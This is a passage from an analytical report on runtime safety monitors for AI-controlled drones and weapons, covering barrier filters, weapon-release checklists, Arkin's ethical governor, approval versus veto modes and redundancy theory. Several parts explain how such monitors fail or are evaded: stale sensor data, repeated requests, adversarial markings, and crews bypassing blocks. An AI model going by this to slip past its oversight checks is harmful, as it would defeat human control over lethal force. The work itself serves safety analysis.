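Here u is the acceleration sent to the motors and u_AI the acceleration that the AI proposed. Suppose γ is 1 per second and the AI wants to speed up by 1 m/s². At a speed of 20 metres per second, the filter gives these results:

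| Distance to the edge | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 400 | +5 m/s² | +1 m/s², unchanged |
| 60 m | 200 | 0 | 0, constant speed |
| 50 m | 100 | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s², moderate braking |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s², full braking |

A Simplex switch would let the AI accelerate until h was almost zero and then brake as hard as possible. The filter is gentler, but it interferes earlier.

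Finding h is the difficult part. It has a simple formula for braking in a straight line but not for a fixed-wing aircraft in a turn, so many designs simulate a fallback manoeuvre during flight and apply the barrier condition to the simulated path. This takes computing power that a small drone may lack. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) offers a closed-form solution for filters of this type, which is a formula that gives the command directly.

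The guarantee holds for the real drone only as far as the mathematical model is accurate. If a tailwind cuts the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. Designers can allow for this by requiring the condition to hold in the worst wind they expect, which makes the drone slow down sooner, but no reasonable margin covers a two-kilometre error in satellite position.

### Weapon release as a list of conditions

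A filter can turn a sharp turn into a gentler one, but there is no gentler version of releasing a bomb. The monitor has to allow the release or block it. The natural design is a list of conditions joined by "and":

release = area AND time AND fresh track AND identification AND no protected object AND authority

The conditions can't compensate for each other. A target that the AI identifies with 99% certainty is still off limits if it is 50 metres outside the area. A scoring system that added up points for each condition would be a poor substitute for the list because it could let such an attack through. A missing value should also count as a failure, since otherwise a broken sensor would remove a condition without anyone noticing.

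The conditions on place and time need to hold both when the weapon leaves the aircraft and when it hits. The constraint set and the safe set differ in the same way. If the permission ends at 02:40:00 and the dive takes eight seconds, a weapon released at 02:39:55 hits three seconds after the permission ends.

Suppose the brigade's drone requests permission to attack a vehicle at 02:31:00. The values in this example are invented, but the structure is realistic.

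| Condition | Limit | Value in the request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Predicted impact on the permitted stretch of road | 90 m inside its end | Pass |
| Time | Impact before 02:40:00 | 02:31:08 | Pass |
| Fresh track | Last camera fix at most 2 s old | 9 s old | **Fail** |
| Identification | At least 90% certain | 96% | Pass |
| No protected object | No house within 300 m, no protective emblem in view | Nearest house at 410 m, no emblem | Pass |
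| Authority | Operator's approval for this track, at most 30 s old | 12 s old | Pass |

Trees hid the vehicle nine seconds ago, and the tracker has repeated its last known position ever since. The monitor blocks the request even though five of the six conditions pass. This is correct because the old position also makes the other checks unreliable. At 15 metres per second, the vehicle could have moved 135 metres. It might now be beyond the permitted stretch of road, or only 275 metres from the house. The 96% figure comes from an image taken before the trees hid the vehicle, so it does not apply to what is at that position now.

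The drone keeps circling, and the operator's screen shows which condition failed. When the camera finds a vehicle on the far side of the trees, that vehicle may be a different one. The monitor should therefore require a new identification and a new approval before releasing the weapon, even if the track is less than two seconds old.

An unlatched check has another weakness if the AI can repeat its request. Suppose a crane has a 1% chance of scoring above the certainty limit in any one image. If the errors were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 images would pass. The real figure would be lower because successive images resemble each other, but a sensible design would still require the score to stay high for some time.

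The freshness check also depends on where the time stamp comes from. If a frozen camera keeps sending the same picture and the computer stamps each copy on arrival, the track looks fresh. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate failure monitor that checks for stale or failed sensor signals, including missing "heartbeat" messages and values outside a reasonable range. The sharpness test that Aniculaesei and colleagues used would catch a dirty lens but not a sharp frozen picture.

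On an aircraft, the failure monitor prevents the assurance mechanism from acting on bad data, so that a faulty sensor does not force a healthy aircraft into a violent manoeuvre. The pilot or autopilot keeps control. A weapon release check copied directly from this design would switch itself off when its sensors failed, so the check must instead stop the weapon by default when its data is bad.

Requiring the AI to supply evidence with its request would strengthen the list. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe such a design for vehicles, called Certified Control, in which the main controller must send the monitor a certificate showing that its action is safe. The monitor then only has to check the certificate. A weapon's certificate might contain the original image, its time of capture and the operator's signed approval. This would make it easier to detect tampering and stale data, but not misidentification.

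### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known proposal for weapons tries to put the laws of war into software, not just a short list of limits. Ronald Arkin's robotics laboratory at Georgia Tech built a prototype, the "ethical governor", in 2009 with money from the US Army Research Office. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Arkin's governor as the system generally credited as the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning.

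The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out. Its rules are either prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks near cultural landmarks, or obligations, such as a requirement to attack enemy convoys. A permanent store holds the rules from the laws of war, and changing them takes special permission from two key-holders. A temporary store holds the rules of engagement for one mission.

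For each proposed attack, the governor turns the sensor data into simple statements such as "target is in the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It then tests the prohibitions, and a single violation blocks the attack. If there is no violation, at least one obligation must also apply, because the absence of a prohibition is not enough to permit an attack. The governor then searches for an acceptable weapon and release point. It starts with the most effective weapon and estimates the harm at each possible release point. If the least harmful point is still too harmful for a target of that importance, it moves on to a less effective weapon. If no weapon qualifies, the governor blocks the attack.

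The laboratory tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The control software ordered an attack, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The rule protected the place, so it would not have applied to the same funeral in an open field.

In another scenario, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would damage either building and found one from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both. The people in the taxi might still have died, which the program accepted as limited harm. Its search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release point, so it did not check whether a smaller missile would have spared the taxi. The simulation used invented success rates against such a convoy, 90%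 for the bomb and 20% for the missile. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so a lawyer might well want to see the two weapons compared.

These tests showed that the logic could apply its rules to correct information, but not whether a drone could obtain that information, because the simulated drone had already identified its targets confidently. Arkin acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) disputes this assumption, noting that fighters often wear no uniform and that even people find it extremely hard to tell them from civilians.

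*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) makes the opposite complaint, that the governor would be a bottleneck and could block so many legitimate attacks that the weapon became useless. Arkin intended a bottleneck, to force a second opinion before any use of lethal force. Still, the simulation did not measure how often the governor would block legitimate attacks. Counting these false blocks over thousands of varied scenes would have been more informative than a few demonstrations.

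It is unclear whether any armed force has used the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project. His laboratory later adapted the design to watch conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

Other researchers have extended the idea. *Mechanical Conscience*, a 2026 paper on dependable machine intelligence, lists several successors, including Alan Winfield's "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each possible action before choosing one, and Louise Dennis's methods for formally verifying a governor's decisions. *Mechanical Conscience* also criticizes governors for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes tracking deviations over time. For example, ten attacks on the same village could each fall within the limit for civilian harm but together cause more harm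 than any commander would have approved.

### Minimally just AI

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, make a much narrower proposal. They consider Arkin's governor the most advanced attempt at "maximally just" AI, which must work out everything that is ethically permissible, but they doubt that software can do this reliably. Their "minimally just" AI would never propose or approve an attack. A person would choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon would break off the attack only if it recognised a protected object or behaviour that the person had not expected, such as a red cross on a roof or someone surrendering.

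They argue that a few fixed rules need less interpretation than a full ethical code and leave less room for fatal errors. The recogniser may also save a hospital by correctly identifying a red cross, and if it misses one, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the recogniser. This assumes that people remain as careful as before, but they may not once they know the weapon has such a feature.

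Galliott and Scholz reported no test of their own. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) applied a standard image detector to video of a mobile military hospital, and it marked the red crosses on tents and trucks. In trials by two Australian companies, a detector picked out a person with a white flag, a person with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing apart from a rifle. These examples show that the task is possible in some scenes, but not how often the detector would miss an emblem through smoke, at night or from several kilometres away.

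The sensor can be as much of a problem as the software. Devitt and colleagues explain that a coloured emblem may not stand out in the infrared sensors that many pilots use, so a detector attached to such a sensor could miss it. They suggest that hospitals and aid workers could also report their positions over a secure digital network, which would give the weapon information that doesn't depend on its camera.

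An enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store to protect it from attack. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already illegal, and that checking the emblem against the Red Cross's records could expose the deception. The weapon would also ignore an emblem that the people choosing the target had already considered.

A subtler trick is to alter an object so that only the software misidentifies it. One team added marks to a stop sign, and an image classifier identified it as a speed-limit sign every time. Another team found that standard detectors, which must first locate the sign in the scene, still recognised it. Galliott and Scholz find the second result somewhat reassuring but want more research. The reassurance is limited because a serious enemy would design the marks for the weapon's own detector, not for a different program.

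Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. Most were due to human error, in which people overlooked signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. Most civilians do not carry an emblem, so even with a perfect emblem detector, minimally just AI would probably have helped in only a minority of these cases.

### Rules with exceptions

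Recent work on runtime enforcement of ethical rules comes mostly from civilian robotics. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and follow a diet. Each rule has a default followed by exceptions. For example, if the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks for their input on a screen. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

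When several exceptions apply, the last one on the list takes priority. Separate enforcement software tracks the situation and adjusts the robot's behaviour to fit the rules. Staff can add or remove rules without redesigning the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot, and found that it followed the rules with negligible delay.

The format would suit rules of engagement, which also consist largely of defaults and exceptions. For example, a drone might request approval to attack a permitted type of vehicle, but keep watching if people are standing near it. The order of the exceptions would need careful review, because one mistaken line at the end could override every restriction above it.

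The test itself transfers less well to weapons, because a driver on a road cannot tell a drone that he is a farmer the way a patient can tell the robot that something hurts. De Sanctis and colleagues also leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary mission software, outside the ethical rules. A weapon would similarly need a separate, simpler program to enforce its firm limits on area and time.

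### Measured limits and inferred limits

All these designs depend on the values that reach the monitor. Some are measurements, such as height from a barometer, time from a clock, and position from a satellite receiver. These instruments can fail or be jammed, but engineers know a good deal about how they fail and can check them against independent instruments. If satellite and inertial navigation disagree by two kilometres, the monitor can block the attack without determining which is right.

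Monitoring software has to infer whether a person is a civilian from appearance, movement and context, as the AI has just done, because no instrument measures it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the law requires the attacker in each attack to distinguish military objectives from civilians, satisfy the rule of proportionality and take feasible precautions. The first two requirements depend heavily on inference, and the third depends partly on what the attacker has inferred about the people nearby.

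A monitor can check that the AI's certainty of identification, say 96%, is above a required 90%. But the 96% is the AI's own estimate, not an independent measurement, so a confident mistake still passes. Adding a second recogniser to the monitor helps only to the extent that it fails on different images from the first. If both learned from similar images and use the same camera, they will probably share many errors. The second recogniser would also put a neural network inside the monitor, which could then no longer be described as simple enough to verify.

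Proportionality is harder still, since it requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. Arkin's prototype reduced this to a table with five grades of target importance and four levels of collateral damage. The lowest grade permitted no collateral damage and the highest permitted any level. The software can look up the answer instantly, but someone has to grade the target, and the right grade may change within minutes during a battle. The estimate of harm is also uncertain, because a camera does not show how many people are inside a house.

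Even stating the rule can be difficult. Hobbs and colleagues quote the view that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous aerospace systems. A few coordinates can define the edge of a permitted area, but experienced lawyers would struggle to write a definition of hostile behaviour that covers every person on a busy road.

The most practical approach is to replace a limit the monitor must infer with one it can measure and that usually has the same effect. The brigade commander's 300-metre minimum distance from houses does this by using a map as a rough guide to where civilians are, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise anyone. The rule will sometimes block an attack near an abandoned farm, and it will not protect a family walking along an empty stretch of road. But its errors are easy to understand, and they differ from the AI's errors, which is the purpose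 of having a separate layer.

### When holding fire is dangerous

Runtime assurance needs a fallback that is safe in every situation where the monitor might intervene. Vehicles usually have one. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that avoids its neighbour. The US Air Force's system for preventing fighters from hitting the ground rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

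For a drone searching a road, the fallback is to hold fire and circle, which works until fuel runs low. A missile in flight cannot circle, so if its monitor detects a red cross three seconds before impact, the missile still has to come down somewhere. The fallback is safe only if the missile can reach empty ground. Mission planners can choose such a place in advance, but there may be none in a town.

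The most difficult case is defence against an incoming missile. Suppose a missile approaches a ship at 300 metres per second and the ship's gun can hit it only in the last 1.5 kilometres, which gives the gun five seconds. If the monitor blocks the gun for two seconds because the tracking data is out of date, the gun loses 40% of that time, and if the block lasts longer, the ship may be lost. Firing without the check could destroy a friendly aircraft. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that autonomous military systems may have to act faster than a commander can intervene and without communications, so there may be nobody to decide between these risks.

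In terms of the safe set, no available command is certain to satisfy both constraints. Hobbs and colleagues discuss a milder conflict, in which an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary. The decision logic can put avoiding the ground first and accept the crossing, since almost everyone would agree with that priority. There is no such agreement on how much risk to a friendly aircraft is acceptable to protect a ship's crew.

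The acceptable balance between false blocks and missed violations differs from weapon to weapon. Hobbs and colleagues compare lift doors, which can reopen needlessly because passengers can almost always take the stairs, with an aircraft, where a needless manoeuvre may interrupt an important mission. A drone hunting a lorry can have a strict monitor because a needless block does little harm, at least when nobody is under fire. Designers of a ship's last line of defence cannot assume that a block is harmless. They can provide partial fallbacks, such as decoys, jamming or a sharp turn, and can limit automatic fire to fast objects on a collision course. Before any attack, they also have to decide which failed checks will stop the gun, which will only produce a warning, and who may override a block.

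## How the layers are combined and what reliability theory predicts

Two drones with the same AI, the same monitor and equally good operators can still carry out very different numbers of mistaken attacks, because much depends on how the designers connect the checks. They have to decide whether the monitor or the operator goes first, what happens if the operator does nothing, and whether anyone can override a block.

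### Order, silence and override

| Arrangement | Mistakes it catches best | Time it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, then operator | Breaches of fixed limits, then misidentification | Milliseconds for the monitor, then seconds or minutes for the operator | The situation can change while the operator looks |
| Operator, then monitor | Misidentification, then breaches that arose after the approval | The same, plus time spent on proposals that the monitor will block | The operator may rely on the monitor as a backstop |
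| Approval mode | Whatever the operator notices, and attacks nobody has examined | As long as the operator takes | The target may escape, and jamming can stop every attack |
| Veto mode | Only what the operator notices in time | A fixed window, often a few seconds | Distraction or a lost link lets the attack go ahead |
| Final block | Breaches of a limit, even when the operator is sure of the target | Nothing beyond the check itself | Nobody can correct a false block |
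| Block with override | Breaches that a second look confirms | Seconds or minutes for the second look | A hurried operator can override a correct block |

The order of the monitor and the operator affects what the operator sees and how much time passes between each check and the strike. If the two worked independently, their order would not change the share of wrong attacks that get through. A monitor that stops 60% of wrong attacks and an operator who stops half would together let through 20% in either order.

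If the monitor checks proposed targets before the operator does, the operator doesn't waste time on vehicles outside the permitted area. But the operator may take the monitor's approval as evidence that the target is correct, when the monitor has mostly confirmed its location. The approval can also become out of date, because a moving lorry can reach a house while the operator is still studying the image.

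If the operator decides first, the monitor checks the attack at the last moment and can catch such a change. The operator also judges the image without knowing the monitor's result, so the two checks are more independent. Software can compare a position or the time with a limit in milliseconds, so there is little reason not to run those checks both before and after the operator's decision.

Approval and veto modes produce different results when the operator does nothing. Suppose ten drones report targets at the same moment and one operator has time to examine three. In approval mode, the other seven attacks don't happen, even if some of the targets are launchers shelling the brigade. In veto mode, all seven go ahead unexamined. Jamming has the same effect as a busy operator, because a lost link prevents both approval and veto.

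Letting an operator stop an attack that the monitor permits adds a check. Letting the operator fire after the monitor has blocked is riskier, because it removes a check and the operator will do it most readily when confident and wrong. It therefore makes sense to make blocks on area and time final for the crew, who have no authority to loosen those limits anyway. But a block based on inference may be wrong. If an emblem detector mistakes a red road sign for a red cross, a person with a clear picture should probably be able to overrule it, preferably with a second person's agreement and a record of the reason.

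Automated layers can also disagree with each other. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists this as a hazard in air defence. One AI aid might choose the wrong action because another disagrees, and the incoming threat would then hit friendly forces. For a drone over a road, designers can let any objection stop the attack, but that rule would be too dangerous for a ship's last line of defence.

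### The dispute over veto mode

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, oppose a single rule for all weapons. In every attack, they want people to prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, bear criminal responsibility if the attack is unlawful, and make the decision to take a life, which they believe a machine cannot make with respect for human dignity. In their model, how closely a person must be involved depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable its software is.

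Their default is strict. A person chooses the target, either unaided or from several that a program suggests. Anything looser would need an exception agreed between states:

- Approval mode could be enough for targets that people selected during planning, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert.
- Veto mode could be enough for purely defensive weapons that attack objects, such as incoming missiles.
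- A weapon that selects and attacks with no further human involvement would be ruled out, unless the limits on area and time were so tight that the choice of target was really the operator's.

The brigade's drone would probably fail this test even in approval mode, because it searches near a village for a vehicle that nobody chose in advance. To pass, it would have to offer the operator several candidates instead of one. This might be an improvement, since an operator has to compare images to choose between them but can answer yes or no out of habit.

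Amoroso and Tamburrini support their view with the history of Brimstone, a British missile. An early version could only search for targets by itself, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force therefore urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser. At least one armed force thus found closer control worth modifying a missile for, although the case does not show how many mistaken attacks the change prevented.

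They accept veto mode for missile shields such as Phalanx but doubt that it gives much control over offensive weapons. They argue that as those weapons become faster, the operator will be supervising decisions made at superhuman speed, with only "the illusion of meaningful human control". They also argue that automation bias is worse when a person's only role is to override a decision the machine has already made. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, similarly describes veto mode as rubber-stamping, noting that the crew of a Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had less than ten seconds to decide.

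Defenders of veto mode can reply that nobody could approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, and that an operator who sees a friendly aircraft approaching can still switch the weapon off before it fires. This is a good reason to use veto mode on a ship, but a much weaker one for using it on a drone that can circle for another minute while the operator decides.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when necessary for a mission but would have to notify Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The exemption is needed because the ship's gun in the earlier example had only five seconds to hit a missile, and the delay would have used all that time.

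The five-second minimum comes partly from a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene. According to the proposal, people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the scene, and their understanding keeps improving considerably up to about seven seconds. Five seconds is therefore near the bottom of the useful range. The evidence is indirect, since locating cars on a road is easier than deciding whether a lorry in a grainy image is military. The proposal also describes the difference between automatic and manual operation as meaningless at ten seconds or less, which makes a five-second minimum look rather low.

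A minimum delay per attack also helps less when several attacks coincide. If four drones report targets together, an operator with five seconds has little more than one second for each, and less if he was looking elsewhere when the countdown began. The group itself calls the delay necessary for judgment but not sufficient, and wants human approval to become the norm. For weapons that can wait five seconds, approval mode would often take little more time and would not depend on the operator noticing a countdown.

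### Judgment before and after launch

Some lawyers think this dispute focuses too much on the operator. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human control as a series of decisions spread over a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and set its limits. Operators guide and observe the weapon, and end an attack that goes wrong. In some ways operators have the least control of the three groups, because fatigue, overload and machine speed restrict what they can do.

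In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly divide the people who oversee AI in general into those who correct single outputs in real time, those who watch for patterns and have the system retrained, and those who enforce rules and contracts. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An operator who has full legal responsibility but only two seconds to use a veto would be a clear example.

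The Dutch government has gone further and treated control by commanders during planning as sufficient. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that conditions can change after launch. Their example is Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, during which the enemy might move a radar next to a school. Their objection seems right. Early decisions can prevent whole classes of mistakes, such as any attack near a mapped house, but they cannot account for later changes. Spreading judgment over several people is a good way to reduce the operator's burden, but it doesn't replace a late check where civilians may appear.

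### An invented example with 1,000 proposed attacks

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the operator's behaviour matters. The drone's AI proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are wrong, and an operator working alone catches half of the wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong attacks that reach the operator | Share the operator catches | Wrong attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 20 | 50% | 10 |
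| Monitor alone, catches 60% | No operator | None | 8 |
| The same monitor, operator still alert | 8 | 50% | 4 |
| The same monitor, operator trusts it | 8 | 10% | 7.2 |
| Weaker monitor, catches 40%, operator trusts it | 12 | 10% | 10.8 |

The fractions are averages over many repetitions. With an alert operator, the better monitor cuts wrong attacks from 10 to 4. If the operator comes to trust the monitor and catches only 10% of the wrong attacks that the monitor misses, most of the benefit disappears. With the weaker monitor and the same trusting operator, 10.8 wrong attacks remain, which is worse than having no monitor.

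A monitor paired with this trusting operator helps only if it catches more than about 44% of the wrong attacks. With the weaker monitor, the operator has to catch at least a sixth of the wrong attacks that the monitor misses to keep the total at or below 10. Experiments with people who supervise targeting aids can show how far attention falls. The calculation shows only that testing the monitor without its operator cannot settle whether the combination is safer.

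The figure of 4 remaining wrong attacks also assumes that the two checks' misses are independent. The better monitor catches 12 of the 20 wrong attacks and the alert operator catches 10. If the operator's 10 are all among the monitor's 12, the operator adds nothing and 8 remain. If the operator catches all 8 that the monitor misses, none remain. Pairing a monitor that handles area and time with an operator who concentrates on identification should therefore work better than having both checks look for cranes.

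The monitor will also stop some correct attacks. If it blocks 5% of the 980 correct proposals, it will make 49 false blocks and 12 correct ones, so about four out of five blocks will be mistakes. Wrong proposals are so rare that even a false-block rate of 1.3% would produce more false blocks than correct ones.

Adding the better monitor to an alert operator prevents 6 wrong attacks but also stops 49 correct ones, or about 8 for each wrong attack prevented. With a trusting operator, it stops between 17 and 18 correct attacks for each wrong one prevented. Many commanders would accept this for a supply lorry that the drone can find again tomorrow. They might not accept it for launchers firing on their troops, because each false block could lead to deaths.

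An override can restore some of the correct attacks that were blocked, but it may also restore wrong ones. If the operator restores 45 of the 49 correct attacks and 3 of the 12 wrong ones, the total number of wrong attacks with an alert operator rises from 4 to 7.

Crews may also respond to false blocks informally, by bypassing the monitor. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, observes that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who defeat safeguards that impede their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. If a frustrated crew switched the better monitor off for half of the 1,000 proposals, while the operator kept the careless habits formed when it was on, an average of 12.6 wrong attacks would remain, more than in any row of the table. Reducing false blocks therefore serves safety as well as military effectiveness.

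### One fault that defeats several layers

Multiplying failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s, is a simple way to correct for shared causes. It takes two layers that each fail with probability p and assumes that a fraction β of those failures come from a cause that defeats both. The probability that both fail is then:

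joint failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers independent failures that coincide. For p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081, so the joint failure probability is about 0.0011. If the layers were fully independent, it would be 0.0001. A 10% share of common causes therefore makes joint failure about 11 times more likely.

| Design, with p = 0.01 for each layer | Probability that all layers fail |
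|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 0.0001 |
| Two layers, β = 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| Three layers, β = 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Two layers, β = 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Adding a third layer with the same shared weakness reduces the failure probability by only about 7%. Making the two existing layers more independent, so that β falls to 0.01, reduces it by about 80%. A brigade worried about jamming would gain more from an inertial navigation unit that doesn't use satellites than from a third program reading the same satellite position.

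Shared causes become the main problem only once each layer is fairly good. If each layer fails half the time, the model gives a 0.2525 probability that both fail for β = 0.1, compared with 0.25 for independent layers. So if operators really miss half of all wrong attacks, the first priority is to help them catch more.

In a classic example from aviation, the DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems with separate pumps and fluid, and engineers considered a failure of all three practically impossible. But the lines ran close together in the tail, and in 1989 fragments from a burst engine cut all of them. An armed drone has similar shared points of failure, because the operator and the monitor may use the same camera, satellite position and map. Both would also receive a wrong coordinate in the commander's order as a valid limit.

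The value of β is the weak point of the calculation. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from years of maintenance records, but hardly any comparable records exist for an operator and a monitor. The simple model also assumes identical parts with equal failure rates, which an operator and a monitor are not. An enemy can also search for a weakness they share. The model is useful for comparing designs, but an exact failure rate calculated from a guessed β would not be credible.

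### Why unanalysed software gets no credit

Engineers often combine failure probabilities in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. If the accident requires several independent failures together, engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one of several failures would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small.

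The US Department of Defense's *Joint SW Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) tells engineers to set the probability of a software error to 1 when they have no analysis or other assurance to support a lower value. This is a precaution, not a claim that the software fails every time. Multiplying by 1 leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged, so an unexamined program cannot make the weapon look safer.

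Software needs such a rule because its errors are usually mistakes in the requirements or the code, which cause a failure whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. If the monitor's map lacks a hospital, the monitor will permit an attack there every time, even if it has correctly checked thousands of attacks elsewhere. To estimate the probability of this failure, an engineer would have to know how often the drone will find a target near that hospital.

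In the invented example, the engineer would give an unanalysed monitor no credit and count the 10 wrong attacks that the operator alone lets through. The engineer can justify a lower number by tracing each safety function through the design, identifying how the software could contribute to an accident, and testing the protections against those failures. The *Joint SW Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* acknowledges that turning this work into a probability is not a mature discipline.

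Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, applied this rule to several small fault trees. The software's probability of failure is set to 1, so only the operator and the hardware reduce the calculated risk. With an operator assumed to fail once in 1,000 times, the accident probability is one in 1,000. With two hardware protections instead, each failing once in 10,000 times, it is one in 100 million.

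Both results depend on generous assumptions. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is plausible for an operator making a practised response to a clear warning, but not for one judging a blurred image. With the invented operator who misses half, the probability in the first tree would be one in two. The hardware figure assumes that failures are completely independent. A β of 0.1 would raise it a thousandfold, to about one in 100,000.

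Smith also built a larger tree for an accidental launch from a fictitious weapon. Lowering the assumed software failure probability tenfold, from 1 to 0.1, reduced the calculated launch probability from about one in a million to about four in a trillion, a factor of more than 200,000. This is presumably because the tree multiplies the probabilities of several software failures as if they were independent, which is a good argument for the cautious rule. The examples leave out software interlocks, so they do not show how much credit a well-analysed safety monitor deserves.

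### Sagan's warning about redundancy

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, each of which has a counterpart in AI-controlled weapons.

In a common-mode error, extra guards share a weakness with the existing ones or introduce a new one. A larger guard force, for instance, has more members who might secretly help the attackers. For the drone, the equivalent is a wrong satellite position that misleads both the operator and the monitor.

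Another is shirking, in which people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Norman suspects that this is how switches installed upside down got past more than 100 reviewers of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004. An operator who trusts the monitor also checks less carefully. The operator's presence does not change how the monitor checks, but the monitor's developers might leave a difficult case to the operator while the operator assumes that the developers have handled it.

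The last is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because the system seems safer. With the better monitor and an alert operator, 4 of 1,000 proposals end in a wrong attack. If this persuades the commander to send the drone to busier roads, where 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong instead of 20, then 10 of 1,000 end in a wrong attack, the same number as before the brigade had a monitor. The commander has then given up the monitor's entire safety benefit in exchange for more missions, and may not realise it.

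In Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking, one guard working alone is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the result depends heavily on this assumed reduction. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds if each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by a percentage of its current value.

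| Guards | Each loses 15 percentage points | Each loses 15% of current value | Each loses 5% of current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first version, the site is safest with two guards and defenceless with six. In the other versions, extra guards eventually add little but do no great harm. Bunn finds the first result implausible because many well-run sites employ large guard forces. Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards who expect to be overwhelmed may run away, and a larger force can require two people for every critical task.

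*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates adding guards to a security system. In the simulation, common-mode error could make the whole system less secure. Shirking led to wasted effort and worsened the common-mode problem, while overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows that the mechanisms are consistent with each other, but its results depend on how strong each one is assumed to be. Bunn recommends measuring these strengths in exercises with mock attackers. The equivalent for a drone would be to plant wrong targets in training missions and count how many the crew attacks with the monitor on and off.

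### Normal accidents and the case for diverse layers

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already made a more general argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He concluded that a serious accident is bound to happen eventually in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, even if everyone is competent and careful. A system is complex in his sense if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to interrupt.

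Additional safety devices can make a system more complex and cause new failures. In 1966 a zirconium plate that engineers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. A weapon's monitor could cause harm in a similar way if it stopped a ship from firing at a real missile, or if it automatically sent a drone back to base over friendly air defences whose operators did not expect it.

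A drone that can circle while the operator thinks is loosely coupled, so its crew has a good chance of noticing an unexpected interaction in time. Automatic missile defence is tightly coupled, and linking many drones, sensors and targeting programs makes a force more complex. Perrow's theory therefore gives a reason to avoid connecting such systems without pauses between them. It is less useful for predicting how often accidents will happen, because ten years without one would not refute a claim that an accident must happen eventually.

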